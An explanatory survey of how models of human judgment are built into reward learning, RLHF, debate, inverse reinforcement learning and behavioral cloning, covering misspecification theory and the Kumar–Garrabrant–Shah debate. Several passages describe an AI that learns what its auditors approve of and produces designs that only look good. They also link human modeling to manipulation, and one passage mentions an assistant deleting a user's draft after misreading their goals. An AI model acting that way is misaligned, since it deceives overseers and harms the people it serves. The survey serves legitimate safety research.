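# Where models of human judgment are built into reward learning, RLHF and debate

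## What it means for a training method to contain a model of human judgment

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does. The system follows a policy, a rule (now usually a neural network) that turns a situation into an action or a question into an answer. A reward function gives each outcome a number, and training adjusts the policy to get larger numbers. The information that drives those adjustments is the training signal, which may be a game score, a person's rating or a recording of somebody doing the task well.

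In a game, winning adds points and losing subtracts them, so the reward function is already defined, but a chatbot has no such score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists what a helpful answer needs: accuracy, relevance, politeness, the right amount of detail, and honesty about uncertainty. A hand-written rule cannot easily capture all of these, and a system trained on a poor rule may raise its score in ways the designers never intended. In reward learning, developers instead collect evidence of what people want, in the form of demonstrations, comparisons or ratings, and infer the reward from it. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, a network learns a reward from the comparisons, and the policy trains on that reward.

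People make mistakes, though, so their behavior is an imperfect guide to their aims. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give the example of a person who steers a robot arm with unfamiliar controls. The arm moves clumsily, and a robot that assumes the person intended those movements infers the wrong goal. To infer reward from behavior, a method needs some model of how a person's goals affect their actions.

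### Three kinds of human model

A human model is any part of a method or system that represents how people choose, judge or deliberate. Human models enter methods and systems in different ways.

An explicit model is one that the designer writes down. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, a formula in which a person is more likely to pick an option the more valuable it is, and a number β sets how reliably they pick the better one. At β = 0 the modeled person chooses at random, and at a very large β they almost never err. Researchers who work on language models still use β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) keeps it but treats a rater's bias as dependent on the context and the particular answers being compared, whereas earlier work often fitted one β to everything.

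A learned model of human judgment is one the designer deliberately trains on human data. The standard example is the reward model in RLHF, a network that learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives cost as the practical motive, since developers need to ask people less often when the network supplies the reward.

An emergent model is one that a system forms during training without anyone designing it. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on its users' approval, and users tend to approve of answers that match their politics. Although the training code doesn't mention politics, a network will score higher if it can guess a user's politics from the wording of a question, and training strengthens whatever internal features raise the score. The company may end up with a system that models each user, and no engineer could find that model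 by reading the code.

A single training pipeline can contain explicit, learned and emergent models of human judgment. Developers fit the reward model, a large learned model, using a short explicit formula for how preferences produce choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the standard formula implicitly assumes that every annotator shares the same underlying preferences. The policy that trains against the reward model may form an emergent model of its own.

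### People as a source of judgments

A method can use people as a source of judgments without containing a model of them. For example, a program that tunes a hearing aid might try two settings, ask the wearer which sounds clearer, keep that one and try another. An engineer could replace the wearer with a sound meter without changing the code, because the program has no component that represents the wearer, such as a formula for their errors or a prediction of their next answer.

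In RLHF, the policy trains mostly against the reward model's predictions of human judgments and seldom against new ones from people. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes how developers can collect new human comparisons of the updated system's answers and use them to refine the reward model. Between these updates, the policy is also trained toward whatever the reward model gets wrong about people.

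Hong and colleagues write π* for the policy the demonstrator actually follows and π̃ for the policy the learner assumes. The data come from π*, and the learner looks for the reward under which π̃ would most probably have produced them. In practice π̃ is often the Boltzmann-rational formula, while π* includes shortsightedness, optimism, false beliefs about the controls and whatever else affects how people act. Misspecification is the mismatch between the two policies. The hearing-aid program has no π̃, so it cannot be misspecified in this sense, although the wearer can still give bad answers.

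This applies to a method's formal statement, which includes explicit and learned models of human judgment but not emergent ones. If the program that tunes the hearing aid were a large neural network with a long record of one wearer's choices, it might well come to encode that wearer's habits, but the method's formal statement would stay the same.

### Kumar and Garrabrant's case against human models

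In early 2019, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI safety theory, published *Thoughts on Human Models*. The post is about the design of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems whose abilities are as broad as a person's. Kumar and Garrabrant urged safety researchers to put more effort into approaches that do without human models, but said their arguments were not decisive.

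One account of human models distinguishes people's actual preferences, which are what they want upon reflection, from the procedures they use to evaluate outcomes, such as approving of something or finding that it looks good after a limited time for thought. On this account, human models always capture the procedures. For example, a highly accurate network might predict whether people would say yes or no to a description of an outcome. Such a network could be free of misspecification and still mislead a system, because it would predict approval of outcomes that people would reject if they knew more. Better modeling closes the gap between the model and people's judgments, but not the gap between those judgments and what people want.

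One commenter doubted that the distinction holds in general, arguing that "real human values" are a theoretical abstraction that nobody can describe briefly without referring to human judgment. A transit system has plain measures of quality, such as reliability and travel time, but most of what people care about does not.

Kumar and Garrabrant illustrate their main argument with engineers who want an AGI system to design mass transit for a new city but are not sure the system is safe. The engineers run it in a sandbox on invented city data, then on stranger invented data, and read the designs it produces, along with the arguments, metrics and evidence supporting them. Everything looks reasonable. If the system knows about transit but little about people, this is decent evidence that the designs are good. If it also has a model of what people approve of, a design may look good either because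 it is good or because it suits the people who check it. The engineers should expect to be fooled to the extent that a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one.

Suppose that half the designs a system might produce are good and that every good one passes the audit. If one bad design in ten also passes, then ten of every eleven designs that pass are good. If the system then learns what auditors like, so that eight bad designs in ten pass, the share falls to five in nine. The auditors apply the same standard as before, but a pass is now much weaker evidence that a design is good.

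Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independence. A system that models people produces outputs with more mutual information with the human judgment that audits them, meaning that knowing one tells you more about the other. They compare it to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers, which raises the score but makes it a weaker sign that the student knows the material. Leaving out human models does not remove the problem entirely. When engineers reject a flawed design, debug the system and try again, they also select, over many rounds, for systems whose flaws they fail to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this effect weaker because it happens only occasionally, whereas a human model inside the system has its effect throughout training.

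Their second worry is bugs. If an implementation error changes how a system uses its knowledge, they would rather that knowledge did not include human preferences. For example, if the sign of its objective is reversed, a system built to solve puzzles wastes its time, while one built to satisfy human preferences seeks out what people hate. OpenAI ran into a small version of this later that year, when its engineers were tuning a language model on human ratings. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, along with the penalty that kept the text close to natural language. Raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else, and wrote it fluently. The engineers were asleep during training and noticed only once it had finished. The incident did no great harm, but it fits the argument, since the bug could push the model toward what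 people disliked only because the ratings contained that information.

Manipulation belongs under the same heading, because a good psychological model of people helps a system find their mistakes and loopholes. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", they write. They give less weight to the worries that threats from other actors could target encoded values, that detailed models of people might themselves be capable of suffering, and that predicting people might give rise to agent-like subsystems. One commenter thought the claim about closeness proved too much, since a police analyst who trains a program to predict which crimes detectives will solve is not, in any worrying sense, close to building a program that commits the perfect crime.

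The post then names five research programs with human modeling in their basic setup:

- iterated distillation and amplification, which trains a system to imitate a person who has AI helpers;
- debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge;
- recursive reward modeling, in which AI assistants help people to evaluate the next system's work;
- cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system is uncertain of its reward and learns it by interacting with a person who knows it;
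- value learning, the general project of inferring what people value.

Kumar and Garrabrant say of these that the technical results "may in some cases be transportable" to a setup without human modeling, if a purely algorithmic, independent system replaces the human feedback. They don't specify the cases further. A system can be algorithmic without being independent. A program that checks arithmetic is algorithmic and fairly independent of anyone's opinions. A language model that grades essays is also algorithmic, but it learned to grade from human writing, so replacing a human grader with it may keep much of the human model in the setup.

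### What removal would cost

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, agreed with much of the reasoning and rejected the conclusion. In his reply to the post, he argued that human models are needed for good performance. Each bit of information about what people want halves the set of behaviors a system might have, so about twenty bits single out one behavior from a million. The most useful systems will be the ones that obtain the most bits and interpret them correctly, and a system that does so understands people well, whether or not its designers intended it to. A system without human models gets fewer bits, which limits how useful it can be. Shah noted that the post's examples of work without human models, such as agents that people can safely interrupt, penalties on side effects, and confinement, all limit harm, and that making any of them useful would bring human models back in. He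 granted that less independent audits add to the risk, but thought the effect far smaller than that of getting the training scheme right to begin with.

The post had conceded much of this, acknowledging that solving theorem proving would not obviously lead to a better future by itself and that even abstract puzzles are shaped in part by the people who set them.

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is the transcript of a conversation the two held in February 2021. By then Garrabrant had a new main reason for avoiding human models, which answers the police example better. He now held that modeling people is close to manipulating them because an overseer cannot tell the two apart from outside. He thought people might, with twenty years of effort, learn to distinguish a system that reasons about physics from one that reasons about humans, but he saw no hope of distinguishing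 a system that manipulates its overseer from one that helps its overseer legitimately. This made it appealing to rule out all reasoning about people, rather than try to rule out only manipulation.

Shah answered that the line also rules out oversight of how the system reasons. Overseers can reward only a system's results, which can be quite independent of people, or they can also reward the process that produced them. There seems to be no correct, human-free standard for good process, so a system trained on feedback about process absorbs a great deal about the people who give it. Garrabrant accepted this, and Shah said he had not appreciated the point when the conversation began. A system without human models would have to learn how to reason guided only by its results, and its reasoning could turn out to be very strange. Both men considered this a different kind of risk from manipulation,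 but they disagreed about the odds of success. Shah judged a plan based on iterated amplification to be more than a hundred times as likely to work as one without human models. Garrabrant, who was not satisfied with any existing plan, wanted research on both. These are the two researchers' informal judgments and have not been tested by experiment.

Shah also wanted to treat human modeling as a matter of degree, from 0 to 10, and argued that a system's place on the scale depends mainly on its task and much less on the source of its feedback. He guessed that feedback on process might multiply the information about people tenfold for a system that does physics, though he said he made that number up. For a system that does marketing, it would add perhaps one percent, because marketing already requires a detailed picture of people. If he is right, replacing the human with an algorithm changes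 a lot in some settings and very little in others.

Shah and Garrabrant came close to testing the 2019 suggestion in passing. Shah observed that one can run amplification, debate or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with an automated reward that checks only results. They agreed that amplification and debate would then no longer serve their purpose of helping people supervise reasoning. Garrabrant would no longer call the result debate, and Shah likened it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that mastered board games by playing against itself.

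Large language models learn from text that people wrote, and the post itself warned that such training makes human models likely to arise by default. Developers of these systems can no longer start without any human model, but they can still remove or replace particular models in a training method. To see what happens when they do, we can ask what the method assumes or learns about people, what researchers have used instead of that model, and what was lost, whether in performance, in oversight or in the method's purpose.

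## How inverse reinforcement learning models a demonstrator's rationality

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the behavior of a demonstrator, usually a person who does a task well. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Engineers use IRL when they cannot write the reward by hand. Adam Gleave and Sam Toyer point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that even pushing a peg into a hole takes a non-trivial reward function if the robot works from camera images. A reward function also carries over to new situations better than a recording of the demonstrator's behavior does. If a car's reward function captures why a driver slows down near one school, the car can slow down near another that the driver never passed.

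Inverse reinforcement learning models the task as a Markov decision process. At each step the demonstrator is in some state, takes an action, and moves to the next state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. The reward function R gives each step a number. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 one step away is worth 9 now. The value of an action, written Q*(s, a), is the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on.

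An observer sees the person's states and actions, but not the reward or the process by which the person chooses actions based on that reward. Every IRL method therefore needs a model of the human.

### Optimal demonstrators

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) made the simplest assumption, that the demonstrator behaves optimally. They worked out the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. This set is large, a problem they called degeneracy. Its least useful member is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the observed one (an example from *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject in the online magazine The Gradient).

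Several plausible rewards can explain the same behavior. Someone who always takes the shortest road to a shop may want only to reach the shop, may also enjoy the park on the way, or may like every street in town equally and the shop slightly more. Ng and Russell's heuristic is to choose, among the rewards that fit, the one that separates the observed policy most sharply from worse policies. This rules out a reward that is zero everywhere, and linear programming, a standard optimization method, solves the resulting problem efficiently. But the heuristic is a convention, and nothing in the person's behavior supports it over another.

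Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change a person's preferences. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh separated this kind from a second kind, which remains when an observer watches an optimal person in only one environment. The observer can remove it by watching the person in other environments. If the city closes the road past the park, the walker's next choice shows whether the park mattered. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not determine the reward, and they offer a resolution for problems in which the demonstrator also gains something from varied behavior.

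The optimality assumption also works badly when people make mistakes. Suppose the walker absent-mindedly takes the long road one day in ten. An optimal person would use both roads only if they were equally good, so a learner that takes the assumption literally must conclude that the walker has no preference between them.

### The Boltzmann formula

Later methods replaced the optimal demonstrator with a Boltzmann-rational one. Written out for a single action, the assumption is:

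P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q*(s, a))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and β is the person's reliability, as before. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir used this model in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). Their method starts with a probability for each candidate reward and updates it with every observed action.

A learner might compare two candidate rewards. Under one, a person prefers option A to option B by enough to pick it 80 percent of the time, and under the other, they prefer B by the same amount. The learner begins at even odds. After the person picks A once, the odds are 4 to 1 that they prefer A, and after a second A they are 16 to 1. If the third choice is B, the odds fall back to 4 to 1. A mistaken choice therefore only weakens the evidence that the person prefers A, whereas under the optimality assumption it would have ruled out the reward that favors A.

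Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived a similar formula in 2008. Their maximum-entropy method models a demonstrator who earns reward while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. In the later causal version, the person maximizes the discounted sum of R + α·H, where H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of their choice and α is the weight given to it. For a single choice this gives exactly the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/α. Over a sequence of choices the two can differ, because the person also values unpredictability in later choices. They may prefer a junction with many exits to a road with higher reward but only one exit. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy as three separate models, which underlie most IRL algorithms. Hong and colleagues report that practitioners prefer the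 maximum-entropy method to the Bayesian one because it finds a single best reward, which makes it scale better to large problems.

### A person who picks A 80 percent of the time

With two options, the Boltzmann formula becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(v_A − v_B)))

where v_A and v_B are the values the person gives the options. Solving for the gap between them gives

v_A − v_B = ln(P(A) / P(B)) / β

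A person who picks A 80 percent of the time picks it four times as often as B, so the top of the fraction is ln 4, or about 1.39. The gap then depends only on β.

| Assumed β | Inferred gap, v_A − v_B | The person this describes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.86 | Greatly prefers A, but chooses almost at random |
| 1 | 1.39 | Prefers A, with ordinary lapses |
| 2 | 0.69 | Mildly prefers A, and chooses with more care |
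| −1 | −1.39 | Prefers B, and tends to pick the worse option |

All four rows predict exactly 80 percent. Watching the person for another year would confirm the 80 percent but not favor any row. Adding options doesn't help either, because for any β the formula can assign each option a value of ln P / β plus a constant.

Choosing the wrong β among the first three rows often does little harm, because A has the higher inferred reward in each and only the units change. The mistake matters when a system has to weigh the gap between A and B against a quantity it already measures in the same units. If fetching A rather than B carries a penalty of 1 unit, a robot will fetch A if it assumes β = 1 but not if it assumes β = 2.

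Some people do choose as the last row describes in some situations. Someone who is trying to lose weight may take the biscuit four times out of five and regret it each time. The negative β is the right one for that person, and a robot that assumes β = 1 will keep bringing biscuits.

### Why behavior alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

In 2015, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano informally described a much easier version of the problem. The observer has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considered even this version wide open.

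Christiano's reasoning starts from the purpose of IRL. A system that only has to match an expert needs only an accurate model of the expert's behavior. A system that has to do better than the expert needs to know which parts of the behavior are mistakes to discard. "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair," he wrote. Ordinary machine learning cannot supply that model, because it selects for accurate predictions, and a model can predict behavior accurately without correctly dividing it into goals and errors. Christiano thought simple error models were good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one point to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He also doubted that there is always a correct way to separate goals from errors. If someone insisted on a principled account of what the human brain optimizes, the best single guess would be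 something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an AI system to pursue on their behalf.

Armstrong and Mindermann formalized the point as theorems in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017; conference version 2018). They model a person as a pair consisting of a reward function R and a planner p, a function that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair fits the person if p(R) equals the policy the observer sees. To isolate the problem, they assume the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly.

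Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that returns the observed policy whatever the reward. In the example above, this is a person who picks A 80 percent of the time regardless of what they value. This ambiguity is worse than the one Ng and Russell found, because watching the person in many environments need not remove it. Using an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann also show that whatever a helper does, some reward function remains possible on which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy on any reward.

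The obvious reply is that a planner which ignores its reward is a silly explanation, and that scientists deal with silly explanations by preferring simple ones. So Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and looked for the simplest pairs. They found three that are simple and useless:

- a planner that always returns the observed policy, with a reward of zero;
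- a greedy planner, which takes whatever action pays most right now, with a reward of 1 for doing what the person does and 0 for anything else;
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes whatever pays least, with that reward negated.

A program for any pair that fits can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three pairs above. None of the three can therefore be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits, provided the programming language can express these basic steps briefly.

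The same method also produces the opposite of the sensible answer. Given any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward as p would treat its negative. Then −p with −R gives the same policy as p with R, as in the table's second and fourth rows, where β = 1 and β = −1. The negated pair takes about one extra minus sign to write down, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish a reward function from its negative.

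Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the three useless ones, so a preference for simplicity would favor the wrong answer. They argue for this but don't prove it. A sensible pair has to specify how biased the person is in each situation. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full planner would have to include such details. People from different cultures also explain the same behavior differently, which suggests that dividing it into goals and errors involves choices that the behavior itself doesn't determine.

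The conjecture matters more than it may seem to. Assuming that people do better than chance is enough to exclude the mirror image, but it doesn't exclude the greedy pair. Under the greedy pair's reward, the person does everything perfectly, so a system that adopted this pair would find no mistakes to correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that IRL needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation cannot supply these assumptions, a limit they compare to Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. They don't think the problem is hopeless, because people regularly judge each other's aims and mistakes and often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

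### How much a wrong model costs

Published papers appear to contradict each other on how much harm a false assumption about rationality does in IRL. This matters if IRL cannot avoid assuming something about rationality and every simple assumption is false of real people.

Skalse and Abate (2023) study a learner with unlimited data, which learns a reward that would have produced the observed policy if its model of the person were right. The learned reward meets their looser standard for success if it makes the same policies optimal as the true reward does, and their stricter standard if it ranks all policies in the same order.

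They prove that the optimality model tolerates no misspecification, even on the looser standard. The Boltzmann model meets the looser standard for any person who has some chance of taking each action and takes the best action most often, even if the rest of their behavior is odd. On the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β, and the causal-entropy model only a wrong α.

To see the difference between the two standards, suppose a shopper values three cereals at 3, 2 and 1, but buys them 70, 10 and 20 percent of the time because the worst one sits at eye level. A Boltzmann learner correctly infers that the first is the favorite, so a robot that shops for this person will bring the right box. But the learner also infers that the third is better than the second, so the robot brings the wrong box when the favorite is sold out. The theorem implies something similar for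 people whose reliability changes with the situation, as in the context-dependent β of *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. As long as β stays positive, a learner that assumes one fixed β still finds the best action in every situation, but it can misrank the others. The person with the biscuits fails even the looser condition, because their most frequent choice is not their best one.

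*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaced the pass-or-fail standards with a distance between reward functions, which runs from 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically to 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Its results are much more pessimistic. In any model where the policy changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann and causal entropy models, two rewards at almost the maximum distance can produce policies that are arbitrarily close. A wrong β is still harmless, but if the learner is wrong about γ or about how actions lead to next states, the reward it infers can be at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one, however small the mistake.

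Near-ties account for the first result. A Boltzmann person who picks A 50.1 percent of the time prefers A by 0.004 at β = 1, and one who picks it 49.9 percent of the time prefers B by the same amount. An observer would need a very large number of choices to tell them apart, but they are at a distance of 1 because their preferences are exactly opposite. A gap of 0.004 is too small to matter at β = 1, but if the person is so unreliable that β is 0.001, the same 50.1 percent implies a gap of 4. Behavior does not reveal β, so there is some reason to use a distance that ignores the size of the gap.

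The second result comes from rewards that cancel out. Imagine a room that everyone leaves after one step, with a reward of 940 for entering and −1,000 for leaving. To someone who discounts at γ = 0.94, the later loss is worth exactly 940 now, so the room is neutral. Suppose the person actually discounts at 0.95, gets no reward in the room, and passes through it indifferently. A learner that wrongly assumes 0.94 can explain this behavior equally well with zero reward or with the rewards of 940 and −1,000. At the person's actual γ, those two rewards give each visit a value of −10, which could easily outweigh everything the person cares about. With larger rewards, a smaller error in γ does the same damage.

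Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they start from a negative result. They measure the difference between the true policy π* and the assumed policy π̃ by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the person picks A 80 percent of the time and the model predicts 50 percent, the divergence is about 0.19. They prove that in tasks with continuous actions, a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model at every state and still lead the learner to an error more than half the largest possible size. In their example, a person choosing a number between 0 and 1 behaves just as the Boltzmann model predicts, except that for some rewards they hugely overvalue one extremely narrow range of numbers. The range is so narrow that the policy as a whole barely changes, but the only choice the learner sees falls inside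 it.

Hong and colleagues regard this construction as contrived, since it places the bias exactly on the observed actions. Their main theorem therefore adds two conditions. One is that a single reward fits the data best. The other, called strong log-concavity, requires roughly that as a reward parameter rises, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

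where c measures how strongly the second condition holds. Halving the error in the human model halves the ceiling on the error in the reward. They acknowledge that the second condition fails in some simple navigation problems.

They also bound the divergence itself for particular biases. If a person discounts at γ* but the learner assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most 2·|A|·R_max·|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)), where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. With four actions, rewards up to 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, this bound is 400. Compared with the 0.19 above, that is too loose to be a practical guarantee, although the real divergence may be far lower.

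Their experiments are more encouraging than that number. In small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping off course or undervalued distant rewards, and small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. The team also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The team trained a network to imitate them and treated it as the true human policy. As the learner's model moved from near-optimal play toward that policy, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate. The human errors were real, but the evidence is limited. The only unknown in the reward was the pad's position, a single number, and the model improved by blending in the true policy, which nobody can do outside an experiment.

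The two groups agree more than their conclusions suggest. The pay-and-refund reward causes error because it fits the data as well as a reward of zero does, and Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that one reward fits best. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate that assumption. They also object to measuring error by the squared distance between rewards, since two rewards can be close on that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders, as in the near-tie. Hong and colleagues bound the average error over datasets, while Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every possible reward. An engineer who knows that the reward is the position of a landing pad has good reason to rely on Hong and colleagues' result. Skalse and Abate's result is closer to the situation of someone who hopes to learn what a person values in general, because that person's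 values can't be narrowed to a short list of candidate rewards. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidates might make IRL work in some cases, as long as the true reward is still among them.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared different mistakes in the human model. They used simulated people because testing reward inference on a real person requires knowing that person's true reward, which an experimenter would have to infer by assuming something about the person's rationality. This problem affects the whole field. The simulated people planned with altered versions of the usual equation for the value of an action. Some overestimated their control over chance events, some were optimists, some weighed losses more heavily than gains, and some looked only a few steps ahead. The learner had to identify the right reward from a short list, which had 64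 candidates in the main experiment.

When the learner treated these people as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences were often very poor, sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its starting guess. In one grid world, a shortsighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond their planning horizon, and the Boltzmann learner infers that the two rewards are about equally good. A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong amount still did much better than the Boltzmann learner in many cases. Even assuming the wrong kind of shortsightedness worked better, for example when the learner modeled a person who plans only a few steps ahead as one who discounts the future steeply. This doesn't conflict with the pessimistic theorem about γ, because a short list of candidate rewards is unlikely to include ones built to cancel out.

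They also found that a biased person can be a better teacher than a perfect one, if the learner knows the bias. In a simulated highway merge, a driver who planned seven steps ahead drove much the same way however much they cared about speed, so the learner learned almost nothing about their reward. A driver who planned three steps ahead merged normally if they cared little about speed, and swerved off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. One inference method recovered the three-step driver's reward almost exactly, with a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the true reward, where 1 is a perfect match. For the seven-step driver, the similarity was 0.350. In the same way, the lapses of the person who picks A 80 percent of the time reveal the size of the gap, since a perfect chooser would pick A every time whether the gap was 1.39 or 13.9.

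### Attempts to replace the formula

Because getting the type of bias right helps so much, one approach is to write better formulas. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, 2016) inferred people's preferences together with particular flaws in their planning, such as impatience that grows as a reward gets closer. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine, 2018) modeled people who have false beliefs about how their controls work. Both methods rely on the researchers having picked the right flaw.

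*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives an example of how assuming the wrong bias can mislead a learner. A graduate student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline after several late nights because they underestimated the work. A learner that attributes this behavior to impatience may conclude that the student enjoys writing at night. A system trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

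Other researchers treat biases as sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time and computing power. On this view, behavior that looks irrational may be the best a person can do within those limits, or may have been the best in the conditions in which people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this could in theory explain many biases, but object that working it out in practice seems extremely difficult. They also object that it assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution, an assumption they reject.

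Shah and his colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of assuming a formula for it. They used a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates step-by-step planning. It takes in a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. They first adjusted the network until its policies matched the demonstrator's. Then they held the network fixed and adjusted the reward until the output matched the demonstrator's behavior on a new map. They simulated the demonstrators. Some gave in to nearby temptations, some underestimated or overestimated the risk of slipping into danger, and some planned only a short way ahead.

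Because of the impossibility result, the method still needs assumptions. The first is that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, which the paper calls strong because people may have different habits for different tasks. This assumption is not enough on its own, because a person who maximizes a reward and one who minimizes its negative look the same on every map. The method therefore also assumes either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the learner already knows the demonstrator's reward on some of the maps.

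Known rewards let an observer estimate β, which behavior alone did not allow in the 80 percent example. Suppose an observer knows that one option is worth 2 units more than another and sees the person pick it 88 percent of the time. The gap formula then gives β ≈ 1, which the observer can use to interpret the person's other choices. This requires a way to learn the 2-unit difference. The observer could ask the person, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with something as small as the order of the questions.

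Learning the planner could lead to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned much less accurately than an exact calculation, and the harm from this was much larger than the gain. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of rationality did better overall. Chan and colleagues, who avoided this problem in their main experiments by planning exactly, found that a correct model could greatly improve inference. Better networks may have narrowed the gap since 2019, but they would not remove the need for the assumptions.

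In assistance games, the system stays uncertain about the reward, but it still needs a model of how people plan because it has to decide what each action is evidence of. An engineer who wants to assume nothing about how people plan can copy the demonstrator's actions instead of inferring a reward. As Christiano pointed out, a perfect copy does no better than the person, so it repeats their mistakes.

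## How behavioral cloning copies a demonstrator without explaining them

Behavioral cloning copies a demonstrator's actions without inferring the reward behind them. Engineers record the situations the demonstrator faced and the action they took in each, then use supervised learning to train a network to predict the action from the situation. Training looks for the policy π̂ that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, usually by maximizing the sum of log π̂(a | s) over the recorded pairs of situation s and action a. The trained system then takes the action it predicts the demonstrator would take. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a driver who turns right at an intersection. Cloning learns to turn right there, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for features of the whole drive that account for the turn.

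Behavioral cloning copies a demonstrator's choices without a theory of their goals or rationality. If someone picks A 80 percent of the time, the clone does too, and nobody has to choose a rationality parameter β or decide how much the person prefers A. The trained network is still a human model, because it has learned to predict one person's behavior.

Behavioral cloning assumes that the recording contains whatever the demonstrator was reacting to. If a driver brakes for sirens and the recording has no sound, the clone learns to brake occasionally for no visible reason.

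### How small errors compound

When a network mislabels one photograph, the next photograph stays the same. When a cloned driver steers slightly wrong, the car moves to a place where a good driver would not have been, and the recordings contain no example of how to get back. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound in this way. Suppose each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, J is the expected total cost over T steps, and the clone errs with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator visited. Then

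J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

In a task with T steps, the bound grows with T² because the learner has T chances to make a first mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps. With a 1 percent error rate over 100 steps, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100 extra mistakes, which guarantees nothing because the task has only 100 steps.

The true figure is lower but can still be bad. A car that never recovers from its first error would spend an average of about 37 of the 100 steps off course, while a test on the demonstrator's own situations would predict one mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction problem whose formula gives about 29 mistakes at these settings. They also note that the quadratic growth is real in some problems rather than the result of a loose proof.

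Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Engineers record the demonstrator performing the task and train a clone on the recording. The clone then performs the task, and the demonstrator labels every situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. Engineers add these labels to the old data, train a new clone on the combined set, and repeat. The extra cost is now at most about uTε, plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator can recover quickly, u is around 1, and uTε in the example is about 0.01 × 100 = 1 mistake.

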